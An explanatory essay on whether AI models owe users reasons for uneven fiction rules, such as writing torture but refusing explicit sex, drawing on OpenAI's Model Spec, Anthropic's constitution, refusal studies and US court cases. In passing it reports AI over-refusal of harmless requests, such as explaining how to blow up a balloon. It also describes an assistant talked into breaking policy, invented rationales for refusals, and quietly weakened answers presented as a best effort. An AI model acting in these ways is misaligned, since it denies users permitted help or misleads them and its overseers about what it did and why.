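# Should AI models explain why they allow some fictional harms and refuse others?

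## What counts as explaining an uneven content rule

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write fiction on request, but the companies that make them limit what it may contain. These limits are often uneven. For example, an assistant that describes a killing in some detail may decline to write a sex scene. When an assistant declines all or part of a request, it sometimes gives a reason but often doesn't. People disagree about whether it owes users an explanation of why it writes one kind of difficult material and restricts another.

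Suppose a novelist drafting a thriller asks an AI assistant for a scene in which an interrogator tortures a prisoner. The assistant writes it, including the blood. The novelist then asks for an explicit sex scene between two consenting adults, and the assistant declines. The novelist asks why it would write the torture but not the sex.

The refusal in the hypothetical novelist's case is realistic. OpenAI announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025, then shelved it indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September 2026, a Brazilian newspaper column, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), still described restrictions on erotica and gave no launch date.

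### Uneven lines and inconsistent ones

The novelist has run into an asymmetric content boundary, which is an assistant's rule or habit of writing one category of fictional harm or sensitive material while restricting a comparable one. Whether a boundary seems asymmetric depends on which categories one considers comparable. Someone who thinks sex and torture raise unrelated problems will see nothing uneven here, and so nothing to explain.

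Some developers draw such boundaries on purpose. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reproduces a safety configuration for game development, which is a set of written content rules for a model. The rules allow graphic fights and wars, with blood and dead bodies, but not severed limbs. They allow romantic gestures and confessions of love, but not nudity or even revealing outfits. A studio could apply these clauses predictably and consistently, but they contain no reason for treating violence and sexual content differently.

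Other boundaries may arise without anyone having compared the two sides. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026), a paper on fitting models to chosen sets of safety policies, has a separate policy for each category of content. Under the sexual content policy, the system may offer a PG-13 version of general adult material but should refuse or tone down anything more explicit. The violence policy restricts content that facilitates or glorifies harm or gives detailed instructions. A very graphic torture scene is therefore acceptable under the violence policy if it neither teaches nor glorifies torture, while an explicit sex scene violates the sexual content policy even if it is tender. Each policy makes sense alone, and the unevenness becomes visible only when someone requests both scenes.

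A model can also mark a boundary by changing its tone. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six leading models about 400 books, half of which had drawn formal complaints in American schools or libraries. The models refused in only 0.07% of 40,800 replies, but they added warnings 8 to 15 percentage points more often for the challenged books, and sexual content was the clearest marker of those replies. Violence came up more often in replies about the unchallenged books, which the researchers attribute to the violence in classic literature and to Americans rarely challenging a book for it. So the models' caution seems to follow what people already complain about, at least when the models discuss books, which is a different task from writing new scenes.

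Inconsistency, or giving different answers to the same request, is a separate fault. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of decision. Larsen broke down the results by topic for only one model. Its decisions varied most on requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all on requests about self-harm, probably because training gives clearer guidance on self-harm. None of the requests were for fiction, and the models were far smaller than a leading commercial assistant, so the rate for the novelist's love scene could be very different.

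Models can also seem inconsistent because companies quietly change their rules. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, had models from OpenAI and DeepSeek repeat the same encyclopedia passages every two weeks, and found changes that no company had announced. In August 2025, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more text about Israel. If a model writes an explicit scene for a novelist in spring but refuses in autumn, it may be consistently applying a new rule.

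Arbitrariness is not quite the same as unevenness or inconsistency. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) compares an arbitrary decision to a judge deciding a case by coin flip, and distinguishes arbitrariness from error. The coin may give the right verdict, but the decision is still arbitrary because it wasn't based on a reason. By that standard, an uneven rule is not arbitrary if there is a reason for it.

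Users can't see why a model draws a line where it does. Perceived arbitrariness is a user's belief that a line has no good or consistent reason, and users can believe this of a well-founded rule as easily as of a random outcome. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, one user reports that ChatGPT permanently ruled out explicit content, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just promised erotica for adults. The user then asks what counts as erotica. The novelist is in much the same position, with one scene granted and one refused. Sending both requests several more times would help show whether the difference is consistent or random, but it wouldn't reveal the reason for it.

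### Four levels of explanation

The least an assistant can offer is a bare refusal: "Sorry, I can't help with that." The Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should act, gives this as the right reply to someone who asks how to multiply a dangerous pathogen (OpenAI, 2025). An explanation would add little there, since the person asking can guess the reason. But the novelist who gets the same reply can't be sure whether the problem was the sex, a character's name, or a technical fault.

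A category statement names what the assistant won't write: "I can't write explicit sexual content, but I can write the scene so that it fades to black." OpenAI's model reply to a request for a graphic scene with a plumber is very close to this. It is an improvement because the novelist now knows what to change and can predict the answer to the next request, but it gives no reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by the reason given, and under its definitions a pure category statement would probably still count as bare.

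With a rationale, the assistant explains why the rule exists: "I can't write explicit sexual content, because I can't confirm that everyone who uses this service is an adult." *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) separates generic rationales ("this kind of behavior is illegal") from request-specific ones ("counterfeiting money is illegal"). Rationales also differ in what they attribute the refusal to. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and found that 70% of the refusals cited ethics or harm, 6% company policy and 1% inability, while 23% gave no reason. The novelist would object to an appeal to ethics, since it would suggest that consensual sex is worse than torture.

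Even the sensible rationale about age is incomplete, and the novelist will notice at once that a fourteen-year-old could read the torture scene too. The rationale explains why the assistant might refuse to write explicit sex, but not why it refused after writing torture, which is what the novelist asked.

Philosophers and psychologists have a good account of why this kind of answer fails. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, a why-question always has the form "why P rather than Q?", even when nobody mentions Q. P, the fact, is what happened, and Q, the foil, is what the questioner expected instead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty." This is a fine answer if the foil is drinking nothing, but it fails if the foil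 is drinking tea, because tea would also have relieved his thirst. For the novelist, the fact is the refusal and the foil is an assistant that writes the love scene as readily as it wrote the torture. The age of readers fails as an explanation for the same reason thirst does, since it bears on both scenes and so can't explain why they were treated differently.

A true explanation can sound like evasion or a joke if it addresses a different contrast from the one the listener had in mind. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that's where the money is. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist wanted to know why he robbed anything. The paper also reports a test from the philosopher David Lewis: an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite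 something in the history of P that would have had no place in the history of Q. Applied to content rules, this means a reason must hold for the explicit scene but not for the torture scene.

A contrastive explanation gives a reason for refusing one request while granting a comparable one. The assistant might tell the novelist, "I declined this scene and wrote the other because the company can't yet confirm users' ages, and the age-check laws it follows cover sexual material but not violence." This is a hypothetical reason that no company necessarily holds, but it qualifies because the laws it cites cover one scene and not the other. "I can write violence but I can't write explicit sex" mentions both but doesn't qualify, because it restates the rule without giving a reason for the difference.

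A contrastive answer demands less, in one respect, than a full rationale. The philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out, in work that *Explainable AI* (2017) summarises, that such an answer needs only the difference between the two cases and can leave out every cause they share. *Contrastive Explanation* cites a dissenting view from Temple, who held that "why P rather than Q?" is simply a request to explain "P and not Q" and calls for no special kind of explanation. On either view, an answer that deals only with the sex scene is incomplete.

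### Three places to put a reason

A developer can give its reasons in a public document, in the refusal itself, or in a reply to a follow-up question. People write and revise the public document, which can run to many pages, but most users will never open it. A reason in the refusal has to be short because it reaches everyone who is refused, including those who don't care. A reply to a follow-up question reaches only the people who asked, but the assistant writes it on the spot.

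Someone can coherently favour one of these and oppose another. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends public rules partly on grounds of fairness, arguing that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does so that they can question it. That doesn't commit OpenAI to justifying every refusal at length, and the Model Spec asks for brief explanations without preaching. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is also public, but it lets Claude withhold its reasons for declining where that seems prudent, as long as Claude is open about not helping. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi quotes the passage and approves of the openness. A sceptic might take the opposite position, accepting an honest answer to a direct question but objecting to a published list of reasons that anyone could study for gaps.

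### Where refusals come from

Whether the assistant has a reason to give depends on what produced the refusal. Developers train a model partly on example requests and replies, including refusals, and the model may learn a cruder pattern than they intended. Kim and Kim fine-tuned small open models on safety examples and found that stock refusal sentences taught them to react to wording. One of them, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. When the researchers removed the stock sentences and kept only the rationales, that model answered 71% of the harmless but alarming-looking questions in one test set, up from 39%. It also answered slightly more of the harmful requests in another set, 6%, up from 2%.

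Developers use written rules to shape training and can also give them to the model as instructions at the start of a conversation. These rules don't determine everything the model does. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully match the Model Spec, because training lags behind revisions and because a model can learn the right outputs for unintended reasons. A content filter is a separate program that blocks requests or outputs, and the assistant may have no information about why. Li and colleagues hit such a block in 2% of their cases and called it "in some ways a maximally bare refusal". The novelist's refusal could have come from any of these sources and might look the same on the screen in each case.

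### What the two sides expect

People who want assistants to explain uneven rules expect two benefits. Users may accept a rule more readily when they know its purpose. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) offers some support for this, since its participants viewed explained refusals less negatively than unexplained ones. Users may also predict the rule better. A novelist who is told the age-check reason can work out that a love scene without explicit detail is probably fine, and that an age check might one day change the answer. A category statement supports the first guess but not the second.

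Critics say explanations can go wrong in three ways. The assistant may mislead by giving a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal. The forum user's experience shows how hard this is to judge from outside. ChatGPT's flat prediction conflicted with Altman's promise and has so far proved more accurate, though there is no sign that the model had any information about OpenAI's plans. The assistant may also lecture. The 70% of refusals that appealed to ethics or harm suggest a strong tendency to do so, although the requests in that study were harmful ones, not love scenes. Finally, a stated reason may help people get around the rule, for example by claiming to be older once they learn that age is the obstacle.

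These worries don't apply equally to every explanation. Because the novelist asked, a short answer is hardly a lecture, but it could be false, and it could show the next person what to claim.

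## What the published rules say about fiction and about giving reasons

Before arguing with the assistant, the novelist could look for an answer in published behaviour documents such as the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. They are worth checking both for which fictional harms the model should refuse and for what it should tell the user when it refuses. A company may have a careful rule with a sensible purpose and still give its model a sample refusal that doesn't mention any purpose.

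OpenAI's Model Spec contains rules, commentary and worked examples, which carry different weight. Each section has a rule and a label showing who may override it. Commentary, set apart in blocks, is for human readers and doesn't instruct the model. Worked examples pair a request with replies that OpenAI marks as compliant or as violations, sometimes with a short note on what went wrong. When a rule's meaning is disputed, the examples can be more informative than the rule because they show how OpenAI interprets it.

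OpenAI published the newest edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganisation around five underlying values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice. But according to the release note reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the revision adjusts some behavioural defaults and drops most of the detailed style guidance, so a clause from an older edition may not have survived. The edition of 27 October 2025 has a detailed treatment of sex and violence, with sample replies.

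### One rule for erotica and gore

In that edition, OpenAI sorts disallowed content into three tiers. Prohibited content is never acceptable, even if a user supplies the text and only wants a translation. This tier contains only sexual content involving minors, and OpenAI says it keeps the tier so small to maximise users' freedom. Restricted content includes dangerous instructions and sensitive personal data. The model may translate or summarise such material when a user pastes it in, but otherwise may not provide it, even for a good purpose. Sensitive content, such as erotica or gore, is acceptable in suitable contexts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of an earlier edition, lists the same three tiers.

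If any rule covers the novelist's two scenes, it is the one for sensitive content. It bars the model from generating erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, or extreme gore, except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where such content is appropriate. A thriller is surely an artistic context, so someone who had read only that sentence would expect the assistant to write both scenes. However, the Spec's one-line summary of the tier lists educational, medical and historical contexts as examples, but not artistic ones.

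The rule on erotica and gore is labeled "system", which means that OpenAI can change it through its own instructions to the model, but users and outside developers can't. Other rules about offensive material are much easier to override. The model can swear if a user asks for a realistic pirate, and it can insult a user who explicitly asks for a roast. The novelist can't override the rule on erotica and gore by describing the book, although the description might show that the artistic exception applies.

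OpenAI's explanation of the system level offers a clue to the rule's purpose. OpenAI puts rules at that level partly so that they can vary with characteristics of the user, such as age.

OpenAI has since made its treatment of sex and violence more nearly equal for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the assistant refuses both sexualised and violent immersive roleplay. OpenAI's reason, given in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), is that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. Immersive roleplay differs from a scene in a novel, so this doesn't settle how the assistant would respond to a fifteen-year-old who wanted help writing a sexual or violent scene, but it does show that OpenAI can restrict sex and violence together when it has a concern that covers both.

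### Where sex and violence part company

One rule covers both erotica and gore, but it restricts gore only when it is "extreme" and has no such qualifier for erotica. This explains part of the uneven treatment. A beating, a stabbing or a torture scene with some blood may not count as extreme, in which case the assistant doesn't need the artistic exception to write it. An explicit love scene is much more likely to count as erotica, and then the assistant can write it only under that exception.

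Sexual content is also allowed up to a point. OpenAI's sample replies allow a story to be "steamy" as long as it isn't graphic. But sex is restricted once it becomes explicit, as it does in plenty of commercial fiction, while violence is restricted only when it is extreme, which it never is in most thrillers.

Other parts of the Spec limit violent fiction, but for different reasons. A thriller can't include working steps for making a bomb, because the ban on dangerous instructions has no exception for stories. It also can't serve as propaganda for a violent extremist group. These limits concern what somebody could do with the text, much like the violence policy in *Compliance2LoRA*.

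OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore has an exception for artistic contexts, but one of its worked examples doesn't seem to apply it. The user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The compliant reply declines to be explicit and writes a non-graphic version. An explicit version counts as a violation, even though a short story is fiction. Either a one-line request that isn't part of a book project doesn't count as artistic, or the exception is narrower than its wording suggests.

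The only other example under that rule is a factual question about intercourse, which the assistant should answer. So there is no example of an explicit scene that the artistic exception allows, or of a gory scene that the assistant should decline. A reader, or a model learning from the text, sees only a sexual scene as a clear example of fiction to decline.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the newest edition have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach anyone what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The same complaint fits this older example, since a bare request for a sexy story is a fairly easy case. A request from a novelist with 300 pages of plot and one explicit scene would be harder, and would show what "artistic" means.

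### The adult mode that never arrived

OpenAI has been publicly reconsidering this rule since it first published the Spec. In May 2024 it wrote that it was exploring "whether" it could responsibly provide sexual and other adult content in age-appropriate contexts. Many users and developers then supported a "grown-up mode". By October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was exploring "how" to let people generate erotica and gore while strictly prohibiting sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

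Both versions make the restriction look provisional. The later commentary puts gore alongside erotica, so a grown-up mode would have loosened the rule for both. The public promise was narrower, since Altman's post was about erotica for adults. The forum user who complained that the model's behavior didn't match the policy dates that post to 15 October 2025 and expected a December rollout. OpenAI kept the restriction in the new edition of the Spec it issued twelve days after the post. In December it released the principles for teenagers instead, and it later shelved the plan after the revolt that The Next Web reported.

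In late 2025, a natural reading of the commentary would have given the novelist this explanation: "We are waiting until we can confirm users' ages." Now that the plan has been shelved, that explanation is at best incomplete, because the objections from investors and staff may have been about something other than age. An assistant that still told users the rule might soon change would be presenting an old plan as current.

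### Which refusals come with a reason

OpenAI also tells the model how to decline, and its sample replies differ considerably in what they explain. The table sorts seven replies from the October 2025 edition.

| What the user asks for | What the sample reply gives | Level of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for building a remotely detonated bomb | Such instructions could cause real-world harm | Rationale |
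| A roommate advert that excludes white people | The exclusion would be discriminatory | Rationale |
| A pamphlet recruiting young people to ISIS | It would be harmful and unsafe | Rationale |
| The volume of a bomb the user wants to build | It can't calculate quantities for explosives | Category statement |
| The lyrics of a song still in copyright | It can't provide the full lyrics | Category statement |
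| A story about a school pupil having sex with a teacher | It can't create sexual content involving minors | Category statement |
| A steamy story about two people having sex on a train | It can't create sexually explicit content | Category statement |

The reply about the bomb is the best comparison for the one about the train. In both, the assistant declines part of the request and offers something useful, general engineering steps in one case and a non-graphic story in the other, but it explains why it declined only in the reply about the bomb.

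Of the refusals in the table, the one for explicit sex between adults most needs an explanation, because the novelist's question shows that the rule's purpose isn't obvious. The sample reply gives none. A charitable explanation for the other replies is that the model names a harm when it can do so in half a sentence, and otherwise leaves out reasons that most people can supply for themselves, as with song lyrics or sexual content involving minors.

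This may not actually conflict with OpenAI's instruction that the model should briefly explain why it is declining, because "why" is ambiguous. It can mean why this request ran into a rule, which "because it's sexually explicit" answers, or why the rule exists, which is what the novelist wants to know. The train reply satisfies the instruction only in the first sense. The October 2026 edition drops most of the detailed style guidance, so advice on phrasing refusals is among the first things to check there.

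### When the user asks why

The Spec also contains an exchange much like the novelist's. A user asks whether it's okay to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with his wife, and the assistant says yes without judging him. He replies, "then why won't you help me write it?" OpenAI gives one answer that complies with the Spec and three that violate it.

In the compliant answer, the assistant looks up the background and replies that it follows OpenAI's policies, which currently prohibit sexually explicit content. It quotes the May 2024 statement about exploring such content in age-appropriate contexts, adds that the approach may change, and offers to critique the user's stories or help with character and plot. This is better than a category statement because the user learns who made the rule and that its maker has doubts about it, and can check the quotation. But the user doesn't learn what the rule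 is for, unless he infers it from "age-appropriate".

One of the violations is a bare refusal, which OpenAI faults for not engaging. In another, the user persuades the assistant, which calls the line arbitrary and starts writing the erotica. OpenAI objects that the user has influenced how the model interprets the policy.

The remaining violation is more surprising because the assistant gives reasons. It says that there are strong grounds for the restriction, that appropriate use becomes hard to ensure once a system allows such content, and that a clear boundary avoids subjective moderation. It then offers to help with the rest of the story. The reply is civil and its argument is not absurd, but OpenAI marks it as a violation and attaches no note explaining why.

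OpenAI may not want the model to campaign for its policies. The exchange is in a section on discussing controversial subjects, and the rule there includes the remark that banning content "does not imply support for the prohibition itself". On that view, the model should report the policy and leave OpenAI to defend it.

OpenAI may instead have objected because the model made up its reasons. The Spec's commentary on erotica doesn't mention subjective moderation or the difficulty of policing use. If that was the objection, OpenAI opposes only unsupported rationales and could solve the problem by publishing a rationale. The placement of the example probably favours the first reading, but the missing note leaves the second possible.

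The compliant answer says that OpenAI's policies "prohibit" explicit content, but the rule has an exception for artistic contexts, and the Spec uses the word "prohibited" only for sexual content involving minors. A novelist who received this answer would think the rule is stricter than it is.

### The promise of rules and reasons

One of the broader principles OpenAI calls red lines is that people should have "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior". Mowshowitz found the red-line principles unchanged in the October 2026 edition.

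The promise binds OpenAI only in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principle but doesn't require it, so a novelist using another firm's writing app may not be covered. OpenAI also intends to keep the promise mainly through the Spec. A model can therefore refuse a request without explaining why and still not break the promise, provided the reasons are in the Spec.

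OpenAI gives reasons for some of its rules. The model may translate restricted material that a user has pasted in because the user already has it, so the translation adds little risk. It may not write political messages aimed at particular groups because OpenAI's models are becoming more persuasive and the company wants to be cautious. The model will also tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to watch for, although a thief could use the same list. OpenAI admits that this is an awkward compromise, but says that withholding everything with a possible bad use would be impractical.

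The commentary on erotica and gore gives no comparable explanation. It covers what users asked for and what OpenAI hoped to build, but not why the restriction exists in the meantime. OpenAI has kept half of its promise for this rule by publishing the rule without the reason. The assistant can hardly be blamed for not giving users a reason that OpenAI hasn't published.

The Spec's section on fairness would be weak support for the novelist's case. Under it, the model should apply the same reasoning and standards across similar situations, but the section is about how the model treats people. Its example is a proof that should get the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The section doesn't commit OpenAI to treating two kinds of scene alike.

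OpenAI sets itself a much stricter standard for omissions required by a government. If local law forces the model to leave out something the Spec would otherwise allow, the model must tell the user in every affected response what type of information it removed and why. If the novelist lived in a country that banned fictional torture, the assistant would have to explain that omission, while under OpenAI's own rule it can decline the love scene by stating the category of content.

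This difference is defensible. OpenAI bases the duty to explain omissions required by local law on users' ability to form informed opinions, and a citizen who doesn't know that a state has removed something from an answer is in a worse position than a novelist who knows that a scene is missing. Users may also learn less from these explanations than it seems, because "The law here requires it" gives a reason for the omission without explaining the law. Still, the rule shows that OpenAI considers it practical for a model to give a reason for every omission of a certain kind, so it would be hard to argue that doing the same for explicit fiction is unworkable.

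### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on rules for particular kinds of content. It has a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on generating child sexual abuse material, and leaves most other decisions to Claude's judgement. Creative work is one of the goods Claude should weigh. When somebody wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, for instance, Claude should balance the value of the writing against the chance that the information would help a criminal.

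Claude's answer also depends on the operator, Anthropic's term for a business that builds a product on Claude. Operators can change Claude's defaults within Anthropic's usage policies, and the constitution gives the example of an operator asking for depictions of violence in a fiction-writing setting. Claude may still hold back if, say, the user appears to be a minor. The novelist could therefore get different answers from two apps that run on the same model, and the difference might come from a business decision that the novelist couldn't explain even after reading Anthropic's document.

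Claude may decline without giving its reasons, but it must not give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending to have done its best. Even when an operator restricts what Claude may do, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

An assistant could accept the novelist's request for an explicit scene, write something tame, and present it as the best it could manage. Anthropic's rule forbids this deception, which a category statement would at least expose. Claude would have to admit that it had held back, but it wouldn't have to say why.

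OpenAI takes a similar approach to instructions from outside developers. In one example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model complies by saying that it can't answer in miles and giving the distance in kilometres. Giving kilometres without comment is a violation because it would mislead the user. The model doesn't have to explain why the developer prefers metric units.

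So both companies require the model to at least be honest that a limit exists, and neither requires it to justify every limit. They differ more in what they publish. Much of Anthropic's constitution explains to Claude why it should behave in certain ways, which gives the model general reasons to draw on, but few specific to a line between sex and violence. OpenAI publishes a specific line between the two but gives no reason for this particular rule.

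### Published rules and actual replies

OpenAI admits that its models don't fully match the Spec, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that this admission also applies to the newest edition. Cornelißen adds that people can only test how closely the models match the Spec by using them.

*SpecEval* (2025) attempts to test systematically, and across more companies, whether models follow their developers' published rules. It took over 100 behavioural statements from those rules, generated prompts to probe each one, and ran them on 16 models from six developers. The developers' own models then judged whether the replies complied. This is a modest standard, since a company's model should at least follow the company's rules as judged by its own models. *SpecEval* still found compliance gaps of up to 20%. That figure covers many kinds of behaviour and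 can't be read as an error rate for fiction.

Suppose the novelist quotes the artistic exception, describes the book, and gets the same refusal. The novelist can't tell whether OpenAI means the exception to be narrower than its wording, as the train example suggests, or the model is failing to follow a rule that would have allowed the scene. The assistant could explain a narrower exception, but if the refusal is a mistake, any rationale it offered would be false.

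## Finding a reason that fits the line

Suppose the developer intended its assistant to write the torture and decline the explicit sex. Like OpenAI, it published no reason, and someone on its staff now has to supply one for the assistant to give. Most of the obvious reasons either apply to the torture as well or don't apply to this love scene.

### The contrast test

A reason explains an uneven line only if it counts more strongly against the restricted material than the permitted material. Swapping the two is an easy check. "We don't write torture because a child might read it" makes as much sense as the same sentence about explicit sex, so the age of readers couldn't explain the novelist's refusal.

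The word "equally" allows for differences of degree. A developer can argue that both scenes carry some risk but the sex scene carries much more. That would be a real difference, but this factual claim needs evidence. A reason that passes the test may still be a bad one, or may have played no part in the developer's decision.

A reason that fits one pair of scenes may not fit another. The table covers seven reasons a developer might give and three pairs of scenes. In each pair, an assistant would typically restrict the first scene and allow the second.

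| Candidate reason | Explicit adult sex / torture | Sexual content involving a minor / murder of a child | Bomb recipe / bombing scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to real people | Fails if the characters are invented | Disputed | Passes |
| Usable instructions | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The user's possible age | Fails on its own | Fails | Fails |
| Law | Passes where a law covers the sex and not the torture | Passes in many countries | Depends on the country |
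| Payment and app-store rules | Passes if the rules differ | Passes if the rules differ | Probably irrelevant |
| Social convention | Passes | Passes | Passes, but adds little |
| The developer's reputation | Passes, too easily | Passes, too easily | Passes, too easily |

### Recipes, readers and real people

The bomb is the easy case. A working recipe is as dangerous in a novel as anywhere else, because a reader can copy the quantities out of a character's dialogue. A bombing scene doesn't need those quantities, so usable instructions are a clear reason to refuse the recipe but allow the scene. Harm to real people is another, since the recipe could be used to hurt them. The user's age doesn't explain the refusal, because the assistant should refuse to give the recipe to an adult too.

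That reason doesn't help answer the novelist's question. A love scene doesn't teach anyone anything dangerous, and if either scene contained a usable technique, it would more likely be the torture scene.

Harm to real people looks like a more promising reason, because sexual material can badly hurt the person it depicts. OpenAI mentions deepfakes and revenge porn when it discusses erotica. But this reason supports only a rule against explicit scenes about real people, while the rule the novelist ran into also covers two invented lovers. A developer could reply that its assistant can't reliably tell invented people from real ones, and that people misuse sexual writing about their acquaintances more often than violent writing about them. The reply would pass the test if there were evidence for the second claim.

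The argument about age works only if explicit sex is worse for young readers than torture, or if the law treats it as worse. American judges have argued over both claims for decades.

### Sex, violence and the Supreme Court

In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the defendant ran a stationery shop and had sold "girlie" magazines to a sixteen-year-old boy. The magazines were not obscene for adults, and the shop could lawfully sell them to anyone aged seventeen or over, but New York made it a crime to sell them to anyone younger if they were "harmful to minors". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law, citing parents' authority over their children's upbringing and the state's own interest in children's welfare.

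New York's legislature had declared that such material damaged the moral development of the young, and the Court thought it "very doubtful" that this was an accepted scientific fact. It upheld the law anyway, because it asked only whether the legislature's belief was irrational, and studies had neither proved nor ruled out a causal link.

New York's statute also covered torture, but only if the torturer or the victim was wearing underwear, a mask or a "bizarre costume". The novelist's interrogation would fall outside that definition if everyone wore ordinary clothes, but might meet it if the prisoner had been stripped to his underwear.

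Decades later, California tried to restrict violent material the way New York had restricted sexual material. Its law barred shops from selling or renting a violent video game to anyone under eighteen if the game let a player kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault a human figure and also met a three-part standard adapted from obscenity law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to strike the law down, although only five signed the majority opinion.

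Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for those five, gave a historical reason for treating sex and violence differently. American law has long excluded obscenity from free speech protection, and obscenity covers only sexual conduct. Scalia said that New York had adjusted this old exception to fit children, while California wanted a new one, and that a legislature may not create new exceptions by weighing the value of a kind of speech against its harm. A long tradition of keeping violence away from children might have helped California, but Scalia found none, and he pointed to the violence in the stories adults give children to read. The wicked queen in *Snow White* dances to her death in red-hot slippers, and Hansel and Gretel bake their captor in an oven.

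This history also determined how much each state had to prove. New York only needed a belief that wasn't irrational. California was restricting protected speech, so it had to show that its law was necessary to solve an actual problem. Scalia found that most of California's studies showed only correlation and that the effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". California's main expert had conceded that Bugs Bunny cartoons produced the same effects.

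California had not restricted cartoons, and Scalia thought that alone was enough to defeat the law. He called the law "wildly underinclusive" and wrote that such gaps raise doubts about whether a government is pursuing the interest it claims. His reasoning is very close to the contrast test. The alleged harm applied to cartoons as much as to games, so it couldn't explain why the state had restricted only games.

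Justice Stephen Breyer used a similar comparison to argue against the majority in his dissent, calling the result of its ruling a "serious anomaly". After *Brown*, a state could stop a shop from selling a thirteen-year-old boy a magazine with a picture of a nude woman, but not a game in which he ties up, tortures and kills a woman, unless she was also topless.

The two justices disagreed about what the 1968 case stood for. Scalia read it as a case about obscenity, so he thought it didn't support a law about violence. Breyer pointed out that New York's law covered magazines that weren't obscene for adults, and concluded that the case was about protecting children, an aim that applies to extreme violence at least as well as to nudity. He added that people learn well from games, since the armed forces train soldiers with them, and that a violent game might teach aggression by rewarding it. Scalia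 wasn't persuaded that games are special because players take part in the action, since choose-your-own-adventure books had let children direct a story since at least 1969.

Breyer's example shows that harm to children can't explain the line the Court ended up with, but the majority based that line on tradition, not harm. Tradition passes the contrast test because the United States has a long history of obscenity law and no comparable history of restricting depictions of violence. The majority expressly declined to judge whether violent games corrupt the young, so its opinion doesn't settle which scene is worse for a fourteen-year-old.

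Breyer would have resolved the incoherence by letting states restrict the violence too, which might also worry the novelist. A developer that accepted his argument could make its assistant consistent by having it decline both scenes.

These cases give a developer limited support for treating torture and sex differently. The first allows states to keep some sexual material from minors but doesn't require them to, and it left adults free to buy the magazines. The second limits only governments, so a private company may still refuse torture, sex, both or neither. "The law treats them differently" is therefore a good reason only if a law in force where the user lives applies to the service and covers explicit writing. Even then, such a law supports checking ages but doesn't explain refusing every adult.

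American obscenity law applies to material for adults, but probably not to this novel. Under the standard in Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in *Brown*, material is obscene only if, among other things, the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. One explicit chapter is unlikely to remove all of a thriller's literary value. That value is harder for the assistant to judge than for a court, because the assistant may see only the chapter.

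### The murdered child and the abused one

Most people don't want an assistant to write sexual content involving minors but wouldn't object to a crime novel in which somebody murders a child. The reason for this distinction is hard to state, even though it seems obvious at first.

Philosophers call this difficulty the gamer's dilemma, after Luck's *The gamer's dilemma* (2009). According to *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma* (2015), most players regularly commit murder in video games and think it permissible because no real person gets hurt. But no real person gets hurt when a player molests a virtual child, and most people think that is wrong. The absence of a real victim therefore excuses either both acts or neither. *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma* describes Luck's challenge as the claim that it is unclear whether the two acts differ in any morally relevant way.

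According to *The Gamer's Dilemma*, a post on the technology-ethics site IEET, the philosopher Christopher Bartel argues that virtual paedophilia is itself a form of child pornography, while virtual murder is not. This difference passes the contrast test, since a picture or description of abuse can be the forbidden thing, whereas a description of a murder doesn't kill anyone. But it doesn't explain what makes child pornography wrong when its makers used no child. A developer might answer that people can use such material to persuade real children that abuse is normal, and that a murder scene is of no similar use to a murderer. That reason would be based on harm to real people, and its strength would depend on the evidence for it.

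One can also give up the contrast. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* argues that virtual murder is wrong too. Like Breyer's solution, this restores consistency by condemning more, and if it applied to novels as well as games, it would condemn most crime fiction. But the argument concerns simulated acts, and a person reading a murder scene isn't simulating a murder.

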